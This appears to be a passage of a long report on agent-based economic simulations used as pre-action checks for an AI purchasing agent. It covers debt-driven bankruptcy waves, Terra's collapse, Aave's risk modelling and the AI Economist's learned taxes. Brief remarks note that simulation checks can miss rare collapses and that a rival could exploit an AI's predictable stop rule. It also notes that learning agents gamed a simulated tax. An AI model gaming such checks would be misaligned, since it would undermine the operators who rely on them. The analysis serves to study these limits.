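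Mark-0 also limits debt. A firm fails when its debt reaches *Θ* times its payroll. With *R* above the boundary, a low limit leaves some people permanently unemployed and a high limit allows full employment. With a limit between these, long periods of nearly full employment end in sudden waves of bankruptcy. Firms gradually run up debts together, and when the weakest fail, households lose savings to cover much of the loss. Households then spend less, which pushes more firms over the limit. After the wave, new firms start without debt and the cycle repeats without any outside shock. The waves disappear if healthy firms rescue at least about a fifth of the failing ones.

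Gualdi and colleagues tried a simple remedy, raising the debt limit from 2 to 10 times payroll whenever unemployment exceeded 10%. The crises became milder but more frequent. This policy would have passed a check that simulated only the first crisis, because the check would have missed the increase in frequency.

A check may also simply not run for long enough. Even a stable version of the model can take about 200 steps to settle, which is 50 years if each step is a quarter, and Mark I takes far longer near its boundary. A two-year simulation could end long before a slow collapse became visible.

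### A central bank that reacts too strongly

Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2015), in *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model*, added a central bank that sets the interest rate by a standard kind of formula:

interest rate = baseline + *φ* × [10 × (inflation − target inflation) + log(employment / target employment)]

The bank uses averages over the last few steps and never sets a rate below zero. The strength *φ* determines how sharply it reacts. (The model allows different strengths for inflation and employment, but the main experiments use the same one for both.)

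Higher interest rates lead households to spend less and indebted firms to hire more slowly and fire faster. If *Φ* is a firm's debt divided by its payroll, the two speeds become

*η*<sub>+</sub> = *R* × *η*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *ΓΦ*) and *η*<sub>−</sub> = *η*<sub>0</sub> × (1 + *ΓΦ*)

where *Γ* is normally 50 times the real interest rate, meaning the loan rate minus inflation, and neither speed can be negative. Take a firm whose debt equals its payroll, with *R* = 2. At a real interest rate of zero it hires twice as fast as it fires. At 0.67% per step the speeds are equal, and at 2% it stops hiring altogether and fires at twice its normal speed. An interest rate can therefore push firms towards the behaviour that made the first version of the economy collapse.

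In the main experiment, 33% of workers are unemployed if the bank does not react. If the bank reacts with a strength of 0.5, unemployment falls to about 7%, close to its target of 5%. With a strength of 1, unemployment and inflation swing violently, in cycles of about four years if each step is a month.

Gualdi and colleagues attribute the swings to a nearby threshold, a baseline interest rate of roughly 1.3% per step, above which unemployment in the model jumps to about 30%. The model's rules suggest how the bank sets off the swings. When unemployment rises, a strongly reacting bank cuts the interest rate sharply, and firms hire and borrow. Prices then rise, the bank raises the rate just as sharply, and firms that have recently taken on debt start firing workers. Because the bank relies on averages of past data, it keeps pushing in the same direction for a while after the economy has turned.

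The strength at which the policy becomes dangerous varies with details that would be hard to measure in a real economy:

| Debt limit (times payroll) | Who reacts to interest rates | Strength at which instability begins | Is a strength of 1 safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | firms and households | between 0.5 and 1 | no |
| 3 | firms and households | about 1.3 | yes |
| 3 | firms only | about 0.9 | no |
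| 3 | households only | about 0.5 | no |

An operator who believed that banks cut firms off at three times payroll would approve a strength of 1. If the true limit were two times payroll, that policy would wreck the economy. Leaving out a mechanism can also reverse the result, and in this model it makes a safe policy look dangerous. Gualdi and colleagues cannot fully explain why the economy is more stable when both groups react, and they warn that the exact thresholds may not hold in a real economy.

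The choice of model matters even more, because standard equilibrium models and Mark-0 give opposite advice about the same action. In standard equilibrium models, a weak response to inflation causes instability and a strong one prevents it, because people expect the bank to act and adjust their plans in advance. People in Mark-0 look only at the past and present. Testing either kind of model against past data runs into the Lucas critique, since people's expectations depend on how the bank has behaved so far.

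### Searching for dangerous combinations

Only two parameters matter much in the first version of Mark-0, so a modeller could draw the model's boundaries by hand. With dozens of parameters, trying every combination is impossible. In *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021) developed a search that follows the few parameter combinations with large effects.

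They start from one setting of the model and change each parameter up and down by about 10%, recording how the path of unemployment responds. From these responses they calculate a matrix whose entry for parameters *i* and *j* is

*H<sub>ij</sub>* = average of (change in unemployment per unit change in log *i*) × (the same for log *j*)

after scaling unemployment by its typical level. The matrix's eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and the eigenvalue *λ* of each one measures how strongly moving along it changes the outcome. Combinations with large eigenvalues are "stiff" and those with small ones are "sloppy". The distance one can move before the outcome changes by a given amount is proportional to 1/√*λ*. In Mark-0, the smallest eigenvalues are around 100,000 times smaller than the largest, so one has to move about 300 times as far along the sloppiest combination to have the same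 effect.

The stiffest combination usually points towards the nearest tipping point. The search takes a step along it, or sometimes along the second stiffest, then recalculates the matrix and steps again. A rule stops the search from repeatedly crossing the same boundary.

With only two parameters free to vary, the best of three searches found all four kinds of economy: full employment, full unemployment, lasting partial unemployment and recurring crises. Another missed the recurring crises, which occur only in small pockets of the parameter space, and the third found just two kinds. The results were weaker with all 14 parameters free to vary. The search that had done best now missed full employment, and another found only different levels of partial unemployment. With two parameters, the search needed about 640 runs, compared with 580 for an ordinary method that spreads its samples evenly.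 Naumann-Woleske and colleagues expect the search to need relatively less computation with more parameters, but they did not make that comparison.

Its most useful result was identifying a parameter that the original team had overlooked, the share of their money that households plan to spend. Most stiff combinations also involved several parameters, so varying parameters one at a time may miss a boundary. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) varies them one at a time in a larger model economy, which limits its conclusions. It repeats the simulation until each estimate reaches a stated precision, which is better than choosing the number of runs by habit. It found that financial settings had the strongest effects and that the settings for how agents switch between ways of forming expectations had little effect, but those weak settings could still matter in combination.

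Other recent methods train a fast approximation of the simulator, called a surrogate, and use it to look for thresholds. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) applies this to an ecological model, using 3,250 exploratory runs and a second batch of 13,000. A species in the model tends to die out once hunting zones cover more than about 31% of the area. Most of the variation in outcomes comes from interactions between parameters. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) locates a tipping point by looking for settings where the outcome is most uncertain. In its example, agents move when they cannot tolerate their surroundings, and the level of intolerance that tips the system depends on how crowded it is. Neither method is specific to ecology or crowding, but an economic model with hundreds of parameters would be a harder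 test.

For a pre-action check, all these searches would need to look for the parameters that change the *effect* of a particular action. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues look for parameters that change unemployment. The two sets of parameters can differ, because settings that fit history equally well may still produce different effects under a new policy. An operator could adapt the method by calculating the matrix from the deviation *D(h)* between paired runs.

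### Calm history and average results

Data from good years are little help in judging how close an economy is to a boundary. In the version of Mark-0 with unlimited borrowing and a boundary at *R* = 0.73, unemployment is near zero at both *R* = 0.8 and *R* = 1.6. A modeller who calibrated only to average unemployment could accept either value. If an action then made firms more cautious and lowered *R* by 0.1, the first economy would collapse and the second would not.

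Fluctuations can sometimes give early warning of a collapse. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, describes a quantity that random shocks push away from its normal level and that returns at rate *κ*. Its variance is *σ*²/(2*κ*), where *σ* is the size of the shocks, and its recovery time is 1/*κ*. Halving *κ* doubles both, so an economy should become more volatile and recover more slowly as it loses stability and *κ* falls.

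But some tipping points give no such warning. Bouchaud's example is a restaurant that people visit partly because it is popular. The owner can keep raising the price without losing customers, until one more small increase empties the restaurant. The most profitable price is just below that point, so an owner who learns by raising the price whenever that increases profit will end up there. An AI system that optimises prices or purchases could do the same. Real markets can also fail after quiet periods, as the Terra currency did in 2022.

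An average over runs can also hide a rare collapse, as it could hide the occasional chain of defaults after the tin purchase. Gualdi and colleagues avoid a similar mistake by mapping the gap between the highest and lowest unemployment as well as the average. An operator should report how many runs collapsed along with the average.

Even that count may be unreliable, because the chance of a crisis can depend exponentially on a parameter. In a model by Bouchaud and Farmer, people's beliefs about an event affect whether it happens, and sudden reversals of opinion occur at a rate of roughly *λe*<sup>−*A*/*λ*</sup>, where *λ* is now the rate at which people discount the past and *A* is a constant. If *A* is 1, raising *λ* from 0.10 to 0.12 makes reversals more than six times as frequent. Running more simulations would not correct an error in *λ*.

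### A list of crises without probabilities

Bouchaud responds by using such models to list possible crises rather than to make precise forecasts. In *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, he compares this to the scenarios of climate science and argues that many "black swans", disasters that nobody expected, come from a lack of imagination. The waves of bankruptcy in Gualdi and colleagues' model support his argument, since few people would guess them from the rules for a single firm.

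In 2020 simulations of Covid with Mark-0, the model economy could recover from a three-month shock even if consumption had fallen by about half. If the shock lasted nine months, the economy avoided a lasting slump only when the shock was very mild. Easy credit for firms could prevent the slump, but inflation was higher afterwards. Inflation did rise from 2021, though Bouchaud says it would be "preposterous" to claim that the team had predicted it. The warning was still useful because it concerned a side effect of a rescue that governments were then carrying out.

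In *Quantitative agent-based models*, Farmer (2025) is more hopeful about getting numbers from these simulations. Bouchaud accepts that approach for short periods, citing the British lockdown forecast, but finds its long-run results less convincing so far. The two methods could be used together, with a detailed model to estimate the next few months and a simple one to explore what might go badly wrong later.

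Mark-0 produces only a few kinds of economy, and it kept producing them when its builders changed many of the rules. A reviewer's objection in *a dismal performance* (The American Interest, 2017) that agent-based models "can lead to literally any conclusion" is therefore too strong for Mark-0. But consistent results within one family of models are weak evidence about the real world. Bouchaud himself conceded in 2026 that there is "no smoking gun", meaning that no precise prediction from these models has clearly matched the data.

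The lack of probabilities is a bigger obstacle for a pre-action check. Suppose an action would gain €1 million but might cause a collapse costing €1 billion. Going by expected cost, the operator should block it if the chance of collapse is above 0.1%. The operator cannot tell this from a list that includes the collapse, because the collapse would be on the list whether its chance were 0.001% or 1%. Bouchaud writes that such probabilities can be "unknowable in practice". Mark-0's estimate of the cost is also doubtful, because its rules stop being realistic after a collapse.

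Bouchaud advises governments to err on the side of caution, but it is often unclear which choice is cautious. Blocking every action that causes a collapse in some version of the model could rule out the moderate interest-rate policy that cut unemployment from 33% to 7%.

A list can still help an operator redesign an action. If the purchasing AI's tin order might set off a wave of bankruptcies, the AI could buy in small lots while the operator watches traders' debts, and stop if those debts rise. This works only if stopping undoes the damage, and in Bouchaud's restaurant example, returning to the old price does not bring the customers back.

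## Simulations behind the Terra currency and Aave lending

Stock exchanges and electricity auctions have written rules, which makes them easier to simulate than most markets. In decentralised finance (DeFi), the rules are computer programs that run on a blockchain, a public record shared by many computers. A modeller can copy the rules exactly, and anyone can later look up how the market behaved.

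The DeFi systems Terra and Aave both used simulations to evaluate their rules. Terra issued currencies that were supposed to hold a fixed value, and its design appeared highly robust in a 2019 simulation. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) reports that Terra collapsed within three days in May 2022, wiping out $50 billion in market value. Aave, a lending service, has used agent-based models to set borrowing limits, with much better results. In both cases, the code was easier to simulate than people who lose confidence together or look for ways to exploit the rules.

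### A dollar backed by a second token

Terra's main currency, TerraUSD (UST), was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady price. Some stablecoins hold a dollar in reserve for every coin, but UST depended mainly on a second token, Luna, whose price moved freely. Under the rule in Terra's April 2019 white paper, the system would always exchange a dollar's worth of stablecoins, counted at their target price, for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, and vice versa.

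Suppose UST falls to 90 cents. A trader buys 100 UST for $90, exchanges them for $100 worth of newly created Luna, sells the Luna and keeps $10. The system destroys the 100 UST, and traders repeat this until UST is scarce enough to return to a dollar. Existing Luna holders bear the cost because each new token dilutes their holdings.

The design therefore depends on what Luna is worth. Luna's holders earned the fees that people paid to use the currency, so an earlier stability analysis by Terra valued Luna like shares in a payments company:

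value of Luna = *f* × *S* × *V* × *m*

Here *f* is the fee, *S* is the value of the stablecoins in circulation, *V* is how many times a year each coin is spent, and *m* is how many years' worth of fees investors will pay for Luna. If every holder wants to cash out, Luna must be worth at least *S*, so *f* × *V* × *m* must be at least 1. Terra's analysts assumed that *V* was 10 and *m* was 5, the multiple at which American Express traded at the bottom of the 2008 crisis. With a 2% fee, the product is exactly 1, and they concluded that the currency would stay solvent even if demand fell by nearly 100%.

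The flaw is that if nearly everybody stops using a currency, nearly all its fees disappear too. American Express is a poor guide here because, as the analysts themselves pointed out, its share price had collapsed but its revenue had not. Suppose instead that a fraction *x* of demand disappears and investors value Luna by the fees that remain. Luna can then absorb the fall only if

(1 − *x*) × *f* × *V* × *m* ≥ *x*

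The white paper set the normal fee at 0.1% and capped it at 1%, half of what the solvency calculation required. With the analysts' other numbers, the largest fall that Luna could absorb is:

| Fee | *f* × *V* × *m* | Largest fall in demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (solvency calculation) | 1 | 50% |
| 1% (white paper's cap) | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1% (white paper's normal fee) | 0.05 | 5% |

Even these figures are generous, since they assume that investors go on paying five years' fees for Luna while users are leaving.

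The analysts thought a large fall in demand was unlikely because they assumed each online merchant would decide whether to leave independently of the others. Departures would then average out as more merchants joined, so the analysts expected demand to fall by no more than 21% once the currency was three years old. But in a run, people leave because others are leaving, so departures don't average out even with many users.

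### A million simulated years

The later *Stability Stress Test* (2019), by Terra's Nicholas Platias and the Harvard finance professor Marco Di Maggio, used a simulation. Brunet's *Marco Di Maggio*, a hostile essay about Di Maggio's role, quotes the paper's conclusion that "1 million years' worth of simulation data" showed the peg (the fixed price) to be highly robust under two forms of stress.

Klages-Mundt and Minca (2020), in *While Stability Lasts*, list the test among models that generate scenarios by Brownian motion and leave out feedback from the market. In the usual version, called geometric Brownian motion, a quantity *D* such as demand changes by a random percentage at each step:

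*D<sub>t+1</sub>* = *D<sub>t</sub>* × *e*<sup>*μ* + *σε*</sup>

where *μ* is the average growth, *σ* is the volatility and *ε* is a fresh draw from a bell curve. Yesterday's fall has no influence on today's draw. By this description the stress test was not agent-based, because it had no simulated holders who watched the price and decided whether to sell.

Simulating more years, even a million, does not help if the process that generates them cannot produce a run. With a hypothetical daily volatility of 5% and no average growth, a fall of 60% within three days is more than ten standard deviations from the average, and a million simulated years would almost certainly not contain one. If each day's fall frightened more holders into selling, a bad first day could lead to the same loss.

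Terra also had a growth model that covered ten years in monthly steps. It too took users' inclination to hold the currency as an outside input, so it could show what would happen if people lost interest but not whether the system would cause them to. When UST's total value was still about $700 million, Delphi Digital, a research firm, warned that creating Luna to buy back stablecoins could start a downward cycle.

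### What changed before the collapse

Di Maggio later told the *Financial Times*, in remarks that Brunet reproduces, that the test, which had concerned a currency pegged to the Korean won, was no longer relevant to the system that failed. Terra had since launched Anchor, a service that took deposits of UST and lent them out. Depositors were originally meant to earn whatever borrowers paid, but Do Kwon, Terra's co-founder, fixed the return at about 20% a year and subsidised it, which attracted some $15 billion. Di Maggio said the research team had warned Terra's leaders about this and they had ignored the warning.

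The point about Anchor is fair, because shoppers who hold a currency to pay for things have many different reasons to stop, while Anchor's depositors would all leave if they doubted that the 20% interest rate would last. The point about the won is weak, because the 2019 white paper, which Di Maggio co-wrote, already planned a dollar version that worked by the same exchange with Luna.

Terra also changed the exchange itself. Under the white paper's design, a swap of any size would receive full value. According to *Market*, a part of Terra's technical documentation, the working system priced swaps as if they passed through a pool of limited size. If the pool holds 1,000 units of stablecoin and an equal value of Luna, someone who swaps 100 units gets Luna worth only 90.91, and someone who swaps 1,000 gets only half their money's worth. The pool refills over time. It was meant to stop traders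 from manipulating the exchange, but it also penalised everyone who left at a busy moment. According to Blockworks' *Terra's Columbus-5 Sets Sail, Here's What to Expect*, the Columbus-5 upgrade also made Terra destroy all the Luna that people exchanged for UST, whereas a large part had previously gone into a community fund.

Someone would have had to rerun Terra's test to include Anchor's depositors, and nothing obliged the company to do so. An operator who lets an AI act after checking its plan in a simulation faces the same problem whenever the plan changes afterwards, because the approval covers only the version that was simulated.

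When UST briefly fell to 96 cents in May 2021, Jump Trading, a Chicago firm, secretly bought more than 62 million UST to push the price back up, according to court filings later reported by Fortune (2023). Kwon presented the recovery as proof that the algorithm could heal itself. Anyone who validated a simulator against that episode without knowing about the purchases would have attributed their effect to the exchange rule. Historical data can contain undisclosed interventions even on a public blockchain, where traders appear only under pseudonyms.

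### The run of May 2022

On 7 May 2022, a few large holders of UST changed their positions. Liu and colleagues traced the transactions and found that other large traders followed, because the blockchain let investors see one another's transactions. Wealthier and more sophisticated investors left first and lost much less than poorer ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the run to growing doubts that the system could last, and consider it unlikely that one manipulator caused it.

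As holders sold, UST fell below a dollar. Exchanging UST for Luna should have restored the peg, but the limited pool weakened this mechanism by giving people less than a dollar's worth of Luna for each coin. Many holders sold their UST on the market instead, and Cho (2023) notes that such selling accelerated the break from the peg. Those who did get Luna sold it, which lowered its price, so each further redemption required more new tokens. When Luna was worth $73, redeeming $1 billion of UST would have created about 14 million tokens. At 81 cents, which Luna reached by 11 May, it would have created more than 1.2 billion, exceeding the total supply planned in the white paper.

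Kwon's side pledged over $1 billion in Bitcoin and UST to support the price, but this failed. He then backed a proposal to raise the system's capacity to exchange UST for Luna from $293 million to about $1.2 billion, Fortune (2022) reported on 11 May. This would have let holders exit UST faster, but it would also have created Luna faster when hardly anyone wanted to buy it. The blockchain's operators halted it on 13 May.

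The failed assumption was that Luna would keep its value when UST was in trouble. *Can Stablecoins be Stable?*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, states that a peg like UST's can absorb small shocks but breaks when holders want to redeem more than all the Luna is worth. The peg also needs demand to keep growing, because Luna's price depends on the expectation of future coins. Doubts about UST therefore lowered the value of Luna, the only thing that could pay UST holders back.

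Such a loss of confidence is self-fulfilling and hard to simulate, even for a modeller who knows to look for it. In the economist Uhlig's theory, each holder sells once the chance that the system will stop honouring redemptions passes a personal threshold. Uhlig estimates that most UST holders waited until that chance was rather high.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a group's behavior can depend heavily on its exact mix of thresholds. Suppose ten people hold a currency. The first sells for private reasons, the second sells after seeing one sale, the third after two, and so on, until all ten have sold. If the second person instead waits for two sales, the first person sells and nobody follows. Nobody could tell these two groups apart using a survey or price history from quiet times. Mark-0 has the same problem near its tipping points.

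Publishing a simulation can also change the thresholds at which people act. Holders who read that a peg is highly robust may wait longer before they sell. If a central bank announced that a proposed action had failed its check because it might set off a run on a lender, depositors could start the run even if the bank never took the action.

Kwon and the company behind Terra agreed to pay more than $4.5 billion after a US jury found them liable for fraud, according to the SEC (2024). The Singapore International Commercial Court (2026) records that the defendants in a later case over the collapse conceded that it was false and fraudulent to claim UST would hold its price regardless of market size, volatility or demand.

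*Learning from Terra-Luna* (Bernardo, 2026) simulates Terra's collapse and tests several redesigns, some with partial reserves in Bitcoin or another stablecoin. In the simulations, the best redesigns reduced the number of collapses under extreme conditions by 60.6% to 95.8%. The improvement is plausible, but Terra's actual Bitcoin reserve did not prevent the collapse.

### Collateral, liquidation and bad debt on Aave

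Aave lets people borrow one cryptocurrency if they deposit another as collateral. Borrowers are anonymous and cannot be sued, so the collateral has to be worth more than the loan. Three settings matter most. The loan-to-value ratio limits how much someone can borrow at the start. The liquidation threshold, *θ*, is the ratio of debt to collateral above which anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. The liquidation incentive, *b*, is the bonus for doing so. If the collateral runs out before the loan is fully repaid, the remainder is bad debt, and Aave or its lenders bear the loss.

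Suppose a borrower owes $75, the threshold is 80% and the bonus is 5%. Liquidation begins when the collateral falls to 75/0.80 = $93.75. Repaying the whole debt with the bonus takes 75 × 1.05 = $78.75 of collateral. The collateral can therefore lose another 16% before Aave is at risk, and in general this safety margin is

1 − *θ*(1 + *b*)

A larger bonus attracts liquidators sooner but shrinks the margin. The best settings depend on how far prices can fall while liquidators are at work, which depends on how much they have to sell.

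Gauntlet, a firm that specialises in such models, used agent-based simulation to help Aave choose all three settings. It ran simulated users against Aave's own program code under a range of stressful market conditions. Gauntlet (2021) described the result as "actuarial assurances" about when Aave would become insolvent. In a March 2023 summary, Gauntlet reported daily simulations and a recalibration of every Aave market after USDC, a large dollar stablecoin, became volatile. This frequent updating is closer to an economic digital twin than anything the Austrian, British or Hungarian modellers had. On 10 November 2022, Aave's community also hired Chaos Labs, which used an agent-based platform too, to manage risk on the newer version of the service.

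The models have to include the effect of liquidations on prices. Klages-Mundt and Minca give a simple case in which repaying part of a debt doesn't reduce its dollar value. Their model describes Dai, a stablecoin that speculators create by borrowing it against collateral. If people want to hold *D* dollars' worth and there are *L* coins, the price is *D*/*L*. With $100 million of demand and 100 million coins, each costs $1. Suppose the collateral loses value and the speculators buy back 10 million coins to reduce their debt. The price rises to $1.11, and the 90 million coins they still owe would cost $100 million to buy, as much as all 100 million did before. Something similar happened on 12 March 2020, when cryptocurrency prices fell by about half in a day. Speculators competed for scarce Dai, some collateral sold for almost nothing, and the system ended up short of collateral.

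### An attack with borrowed tokens

In November 2022 a trader used the same mechanism against Aave. The trader deposited dollar stablecoins, borrowed a very large amount of CRV, the token of the Curve exchange, and sold it. CRV's price fell at first, then rebounded sharply until the collateral no longer covered the debt. Liquidators had to buy CRV to repay the loan, and because too little was for sale, their buying pushed the price up further. With the invented settings above, a rise of 19% after liquidation began would have used up the safety margin. Aave was left with bad debt that was small for a service of its size.

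*A multi-asset, agent-based approach applied to DeFi lending protocol modelling* (Chaudhary and Pinna, 2022), published earlier that month, modelled users facing price movements based on historical data. It found that the risk to lenders stayed small even when volatility was ten times its normal level. The attack does not contradict this result, because the simulated borrowers only got into trouble when the market moved against them. None of them deliberately built a position larger than the market could absorb so that it would fail.

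Gauntlet knew about this kind of risk. In *A game-theoretical analysis of potential AVAX-USD price manipulation attack on AAVE*, a discussion on Aave's forum, the firm replied that its platform already captured how large trades move prices. It agreed that an attack through AVAX, a widely traded token, was unlikely to be profitable, but said less traded tokens were more likely targets. It also wanted the model to include how quickly a price recovers after a large trade, which is what turned the CRV position into bad debt. The firm therefore knew most of the mechanism but, as far as outsiders can judge, had no simulated attacker that would combine its parts and choose a vulnerable token.

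Running more random scenarios is an inefficient way to find such an opponent's plan. If one plan in 10,000 breaks the limits, 1,000 plans chosen at random will miss it about 90% of the time, while someone who has read the code can find it directly. A modeller can let simulated traders learn by trial and error, as the Nasdaq team did, and learning agents in The AI Economist find ways to game a tax, but such agents search only for what earns their simulated reward. The CRV trader lost the collateral too, so the trade made no sense as a way to profit on Aave alone. An attacker who has also placed a bet elsewhere can gain from a loss like that, and a simulation of a single lending service would not show why anyone would try it.

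### How much credit the simulations deserve

The firms can point to sharp price falls that brought heavy liquidations but little bad debt. This is better evidence than most of the earlier cases offer, because prices, loans and losses are public and each crash tests the limits again. It confirms that Aave's limits were safe for ordinary crashes, but it does not show how much the simulations contributed, since a cautious committee could have achieved the same by demanding plenty of collateral. To show that the simulations helped, the firms would need evidence that they allowed more borrowing than a simple rule would have at the same level of loss.

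The firms that report these successes also sell the service. Chaos Labs describes its simulation platform as proprietary, so outsiders can check the losses but cannot rerun the model behind the recommended limits. The firms have good reason to avoid an embarrassing loss, but their client earns more when people borrow more. Gauntlet's arrangement with Aave ended in early 2024.

In 2023 Aave had to pause some markets because of a security problem. *Aave v2/v3 Security Incident Risk Analysis* estimates that one more week of the pause would add about $250,000 to the loss that only 1% of simulated runs exceed. This figure excludes the large CRV borrowers, whom the analysts treated separately. That is reasonable for describing the ordinary loans, but anyone who quotes the figure alone leaves out the borrowers most likely to cause a large loss.

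A later *Independent Liquidation Risk Analysis* makes no assumptions about behaviour. It runs 159 real Aave loans through the actual program code under four falls in the price of ether, a major cryptocurrency. This shows exactly which loans the code would open to liquidation, but not whether anyone would liquidate them or what borrowers would do as the price fell.

For years, Aave's community voted on changes that the risk firms recommended. Voting gave people a chance to object, but it could take longer than an attack. Software that adjusts limits automatically can respond in time, but it can also act on a wrong price or a faulty setting before anyone notices. Its responses are also predictable, so an attacker can study and exploit them.

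The same applies to the safeguard of buying tin in small lots and stopping if traders' debts rise. A rival who discovers that rule can borrow heavily to make the AI stop buying, wait for the price to drop, and then buy the tin.

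## The AI Economist and tax policies learned in simulation

In a simulation with fixed rules, a rival will borrow heavily to make the purchasing AI stop buying tin only if the modeller thinks of that trick first, but agents that learn might find it themselves. The AI Economist is a prominent testbed with agents that learn, which researchers at the software company Salesforce built to design income taxes. Its simulated workers learn to earn money while a planner learns to tax them.

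In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report that the learned taxes beat a standard formula from economics, and that the simulated workers found a way to pay less tax that nobody had programmed. But in later tests, a small change to the workers made a learned tax worse than no tax. Tests with real people have covered only small games.

### Four workers on a grid

The simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four workers, or 40 by 40 with ten. Wood and stone appear on certain squares, and workers collect them by walking there. One unit of each makes a house, which earns the builder 10 to 30 coins depending on the builder's skill. Workers can also sell wood and stone to one another for up to 10 coins a unit. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take effort.

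A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in multiples of five percentage points. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can observe market prices and what each worker owns and earned last year, but not how skilled each worker is. Real governments face the same limit, since they can tax income but not ability.

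Each worker learns to increase its utility,

*u* = (*C*<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *η*) − *L*

where *C* is its coins, *L* is the total effort it has spent, and *η* determines how quickly extra coins lose their value. With *η* = 0.23, an extra coin adds 0.35 to the utility of a worker who has 100 coins and 0.20 to that of a worker who has 1,000. Workers therefore have less reason to build another house as they get richer, or as the planner takes more of what the house earns.

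Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. One is an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to poorer workers. The other is equality × productivity, where productivity is the workers' total coins and

equality = 1 − [*N*/(*N* − 1)] × Gini index

for *N* workers. The Gini index is a common measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Four workers with 100, 100, 100 and 700 coins score 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. If a tax left them with 150, 150, 150 and 450, the total would fall to 900 but the score would rise to 600.

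The score can rise even when one person is harmed. If four workers have 50, 100, 100 and 700 coins, the score is 300. A tax that left them with 40, 200, 200 and 510 would raise it to 480, even though the poorest worker would lose a fifth of their money. The AI Economist searches for the highest score and does not limit the harm to any individual. Anyone who used it for a pre-action check would have to add such a limit.

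### Why training happens in stages

The workers and the planner are neural networks that start out acting more or less at random and learn by trial and error. This kind of learning is easiest when an action keeps earning the same reward. In this simulation, though, workers gain a different amount from their effort whenever the planner changes taxes, and as they change their behavior, what the planner learned from past taxes becomes less useful.

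Training can fail early because most actions take effort and few earn coins, so workers who have not yet learned to build may settle on doing nothing. High taxes make this more likely. A planner that starts learning too soon also gets misleading results, because the workers still respond badly to every tax it tests.

Zheng and colleagues therefore train the workers for 50 million steps without taxes, gradually raising the penalty for effort, and then for another billion steps with taxes. At first they cap the rates and make the planner choose them largely at random, so the workers get used to many different taxes. Then they slowly reduce the randomness, and the planner starts looking for good rates. Even so, the planner's score swings widely early in training.

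### A contest with a tax formula

The researchers first tried the method on a problem whose answer they knew. In this simpler economy, 100 workers each decide once how many hours to work, and nobody trades. The economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula in 2001 for the best tax in an economy like this. The rate on income *z* is

*τ*(*z*) = [1 − *G*(*z*)] / [1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*) × *e*(*z*)]

where *G* is the weight that the government gives to people who earn more than *z*, *a* describes how incomes are distributed, and *e* is the elasticity, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. An elasticity of 1 means that people earn about 1% more if they can keep 1% more of each extra coin. The higher the elasticity, the lower the best tax rate.

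The planner learned almost the same rates as the formula gives, which is good evidence that the training method works, but not that Gather-Trade-Build resembles a real economy.

In Gather-Trade-Build itself, nobody knows the best tax. Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with the Saez formula, with rates adapted from the 2018 US federal income tax, and with no taxes. The gains over Saez on the open map were:

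| Planner's objective | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of utilities | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) quotes the gains with four workers but not the smaller gains with ten. The simulation with ten workers also used a larger map, so these figures do not establish that the advantage shrinks as an economy grows, but they are a reason not to expect an 8% gain in a country of millions.

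The comparison was generous to the Saez formula because the researchers tried many values for the elasticity and used whichever worked best, which was about 3. When they estimated the elasticity the way an economist might, from how total income changed under different flat taxes, they got 0.87. With invented values of *G* = 0.4 and *a* = 2, the formula gives a tax rate of 26% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% for an elasticity of 3.

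Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this gap to interactions between workers, which the formula leaves out. If they are right, 3 is the value that best compensates for the formula's errors, not a better measurement of how workers respond to tax. Predictions of tax revenue that use it could be far off.

With four workers, the learned tax schedule has its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on incomes just below and above that range. The researchers write that they can't explain such schedules intuitively. Repeated training runs led to similar schedules, so this one is probably not an accident of training, but it does depend on details of the map. In one set of experiments, water divided the workers into two groups, and only one group could reach wood. With equality × productivity as the objective, the learned schedule taxed incomes of 204–510 coins at lower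 rates than incomes below 84 if the two most skilled workers could reach the wood, and at higher rates if they couldn't. A digital twin that got such details wrong might recommend the wrong tax.

### A tax that hurts people who never pay it

The clearest side effect in these experiments comes from the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. Only the most skilled of the four workers earns enough to pay it, yet the incomes of the two least skilled workers fall as the rate rises. Those two have learned to gather and sell wood and stone, while the most skilled worker has learned to buy materials and build. When the tax goes up, the most skilled worker buys less, and the price of materials falls.

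Suppose a builder earns 20 coins from a house and pays tax on what is left after buying wood from one gatherer and stone from another. The builder will build the house only if at least 6 coins remain after tax, and the gatherers charge as much as the builder will pay.

| Coins per house | 25% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Most the builder will pay for materials | 12 | 8 |
| Tax the builder pays | 2 | 6 |
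| Builder's income after tax | 6 | 6 |
| Each gatherer's sale | 6 | 4 |
| Each gatherer's quarter of the tax revenue | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Each gatherer's total | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The builder pays the tax but still keeps 6 coins, because the gatherers have to lower their prices. The gatherers' share of the tax revenue makes up for only half of what they lose. This example is extreme and its numbers are invented, but it shows why a check has to measure incomes before and after redistribution. Zheng and colleagues describe a side effect on what the workers earned, so the shared revenue may have made up for some of that loss.

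They also found it by comparing tax years with different rates. The planner may have changed other rates at the same time, so a paired run that changed only this one rate would give a more reliable estimate.

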